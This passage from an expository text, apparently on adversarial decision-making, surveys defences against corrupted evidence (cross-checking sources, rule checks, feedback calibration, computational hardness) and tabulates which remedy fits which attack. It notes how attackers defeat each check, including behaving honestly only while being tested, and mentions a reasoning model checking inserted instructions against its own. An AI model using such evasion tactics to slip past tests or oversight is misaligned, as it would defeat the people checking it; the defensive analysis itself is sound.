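The simplest remedy is to check an independent source. Someone who suspects a bathroom scale is wrong can step on another one. If the two scales disagree, at least one is wrong, but the person can't tell which. With three scales, the person can trust the two that agree, provided the attacker has tampered with only one. An attacker can defeat this check by corrupting most of the sources, or something they all depend on, such as a press release that three newspapers copied. If the brain does compensate for suppressed MT neurons by relying on other neurons, it is using this remedy.

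A decider without a second source can sometimes use different features of the same input, as the rule in the earlier table did by ignoring the weak ones. Those features must still carry enough signal, and the decider must have a reason to prefer them. An attacker who knows about the change can target the new features. Dropout may have helped some attacked classifiers by shifting them to different features, until attackers adapted to it.

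Deliberation can also check an answer against a known rule. Anyone who doubts that 66 × 53 is 42 can do the multiplication again, and a reasoning model can compare an inserted instruction with the instructions it should follow. This works only if the rule is correct and covers the case. An attacker can defeat the check by changing the rule, finding a case it does not cover, or producing a deceptive input that satisfies it.

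Sometimes the last of these is possible in principle but takes too much computation. A digital signature, for instance, lets a reader quickly confirm who wrote a message, but forging one should take an infeasible amount of computation. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) proves that some classifiers have the same kind of protection. Attackers with limited computing power rarely fool them, although an unlimited attacker often could.

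A decider who understands the attacker may be able to undo the attack. Suppose the signal is 1, the boundary is at 2, and the attacker pushes the evidence on every trial by 1.5 towards the wrong answer. The evidence then reliably points the wrong way. A decider who knows this can give the opposite answer and will be right 88% of the time instead of 12%.

The attacker's best response is to be less predictable. If the attacker uses a push of 2 to reverse the evidence on a random half of the trials, both states produce evidence for each side equally often. TV is then zero, and no decider can do better than chance. So if the decider knows the attacker's strategy, reversing the evidence on a random half of the trials destroys more information than reversing it on all of them.

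Feedback can reveal a shift even if the decider does not know its cause. If a 20 kg weight reads 22 kg on average, the owner of the scale can subtract 2 kg from later readings. With noise of 1 kg per reading, 100 readings of the known weight and 100 of the person give a corrected result with a standard error of about 0.14 kg. This works only if the shift is the same for the known weight and the person. An attacker can prevent this correction from working by behaving honestly during the test, changing the shift for each input or falsifying the known answers. The monkeys that received electrical stimulation in MT could not correct their bias properly because they did not know which trials were affected.

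Language models also need outside feedback to correct many of their errors. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that models often fail to repair their own reasoning without an informative external signal. According to *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025), tests suggest that models mainly struggle to find an error and can usually fix it once they know where it is. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) therefore treats interaction with the outside world as separate from longer reasoning and repeated sampling. An outside test gives the model new information about the answer, which rereading its own work does not.

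### Which remedy can help with which attack

In the table, waiting means continuing the same decision with more samples of the same kind. Averaging means combining several complete attempts by the same method. A new computation means a different method, applied to the same input unless otherwise noted.

| Attack | Waiting | Averaging | A new computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Helps if the noise changes over time | Helps if the noise changes between attempts | Can help by giving noisier evidence less weight |
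| Head start for the wrong answer | Helps unless the decision has already ended | Helps only if single attempts are usually right | Helps if it starts from a neutral point |
| Early misleading evidence | Helps unless the decision has already ended | Helps only if single attempts are usually right | Helps if it discounts the early evidence |
| Shift smaller than the signal | Helps, but takes longer than without the shift | Helps, but takes more attempts | Can save time by removing the shift |
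| Shift larger than the signal | Makes errors more likely | Makes errors more likely | Helps if other features, or knowledge of the shift, reveal the answer |
| Corruption of a minority of samples | Unreliable, because a few samples can outweigh the rest | A mean has no protection, but a vote can succeed if the signal is strong enough | A median limits the error without removing it |
| Corruption shared by all sources | No help if it outweighs the signal | No help if it outweighs the signal | Helps only with an uncorrupted reference or knowledge of the shift |
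| Altered rule or weights | Helps only if the decider still has the correct rule and consults it | Repeats the altered behaviour | Helps with a trusted copy of the rule or an unaltered model |
| Destroyed information | No help | No help | No help without a new observation |
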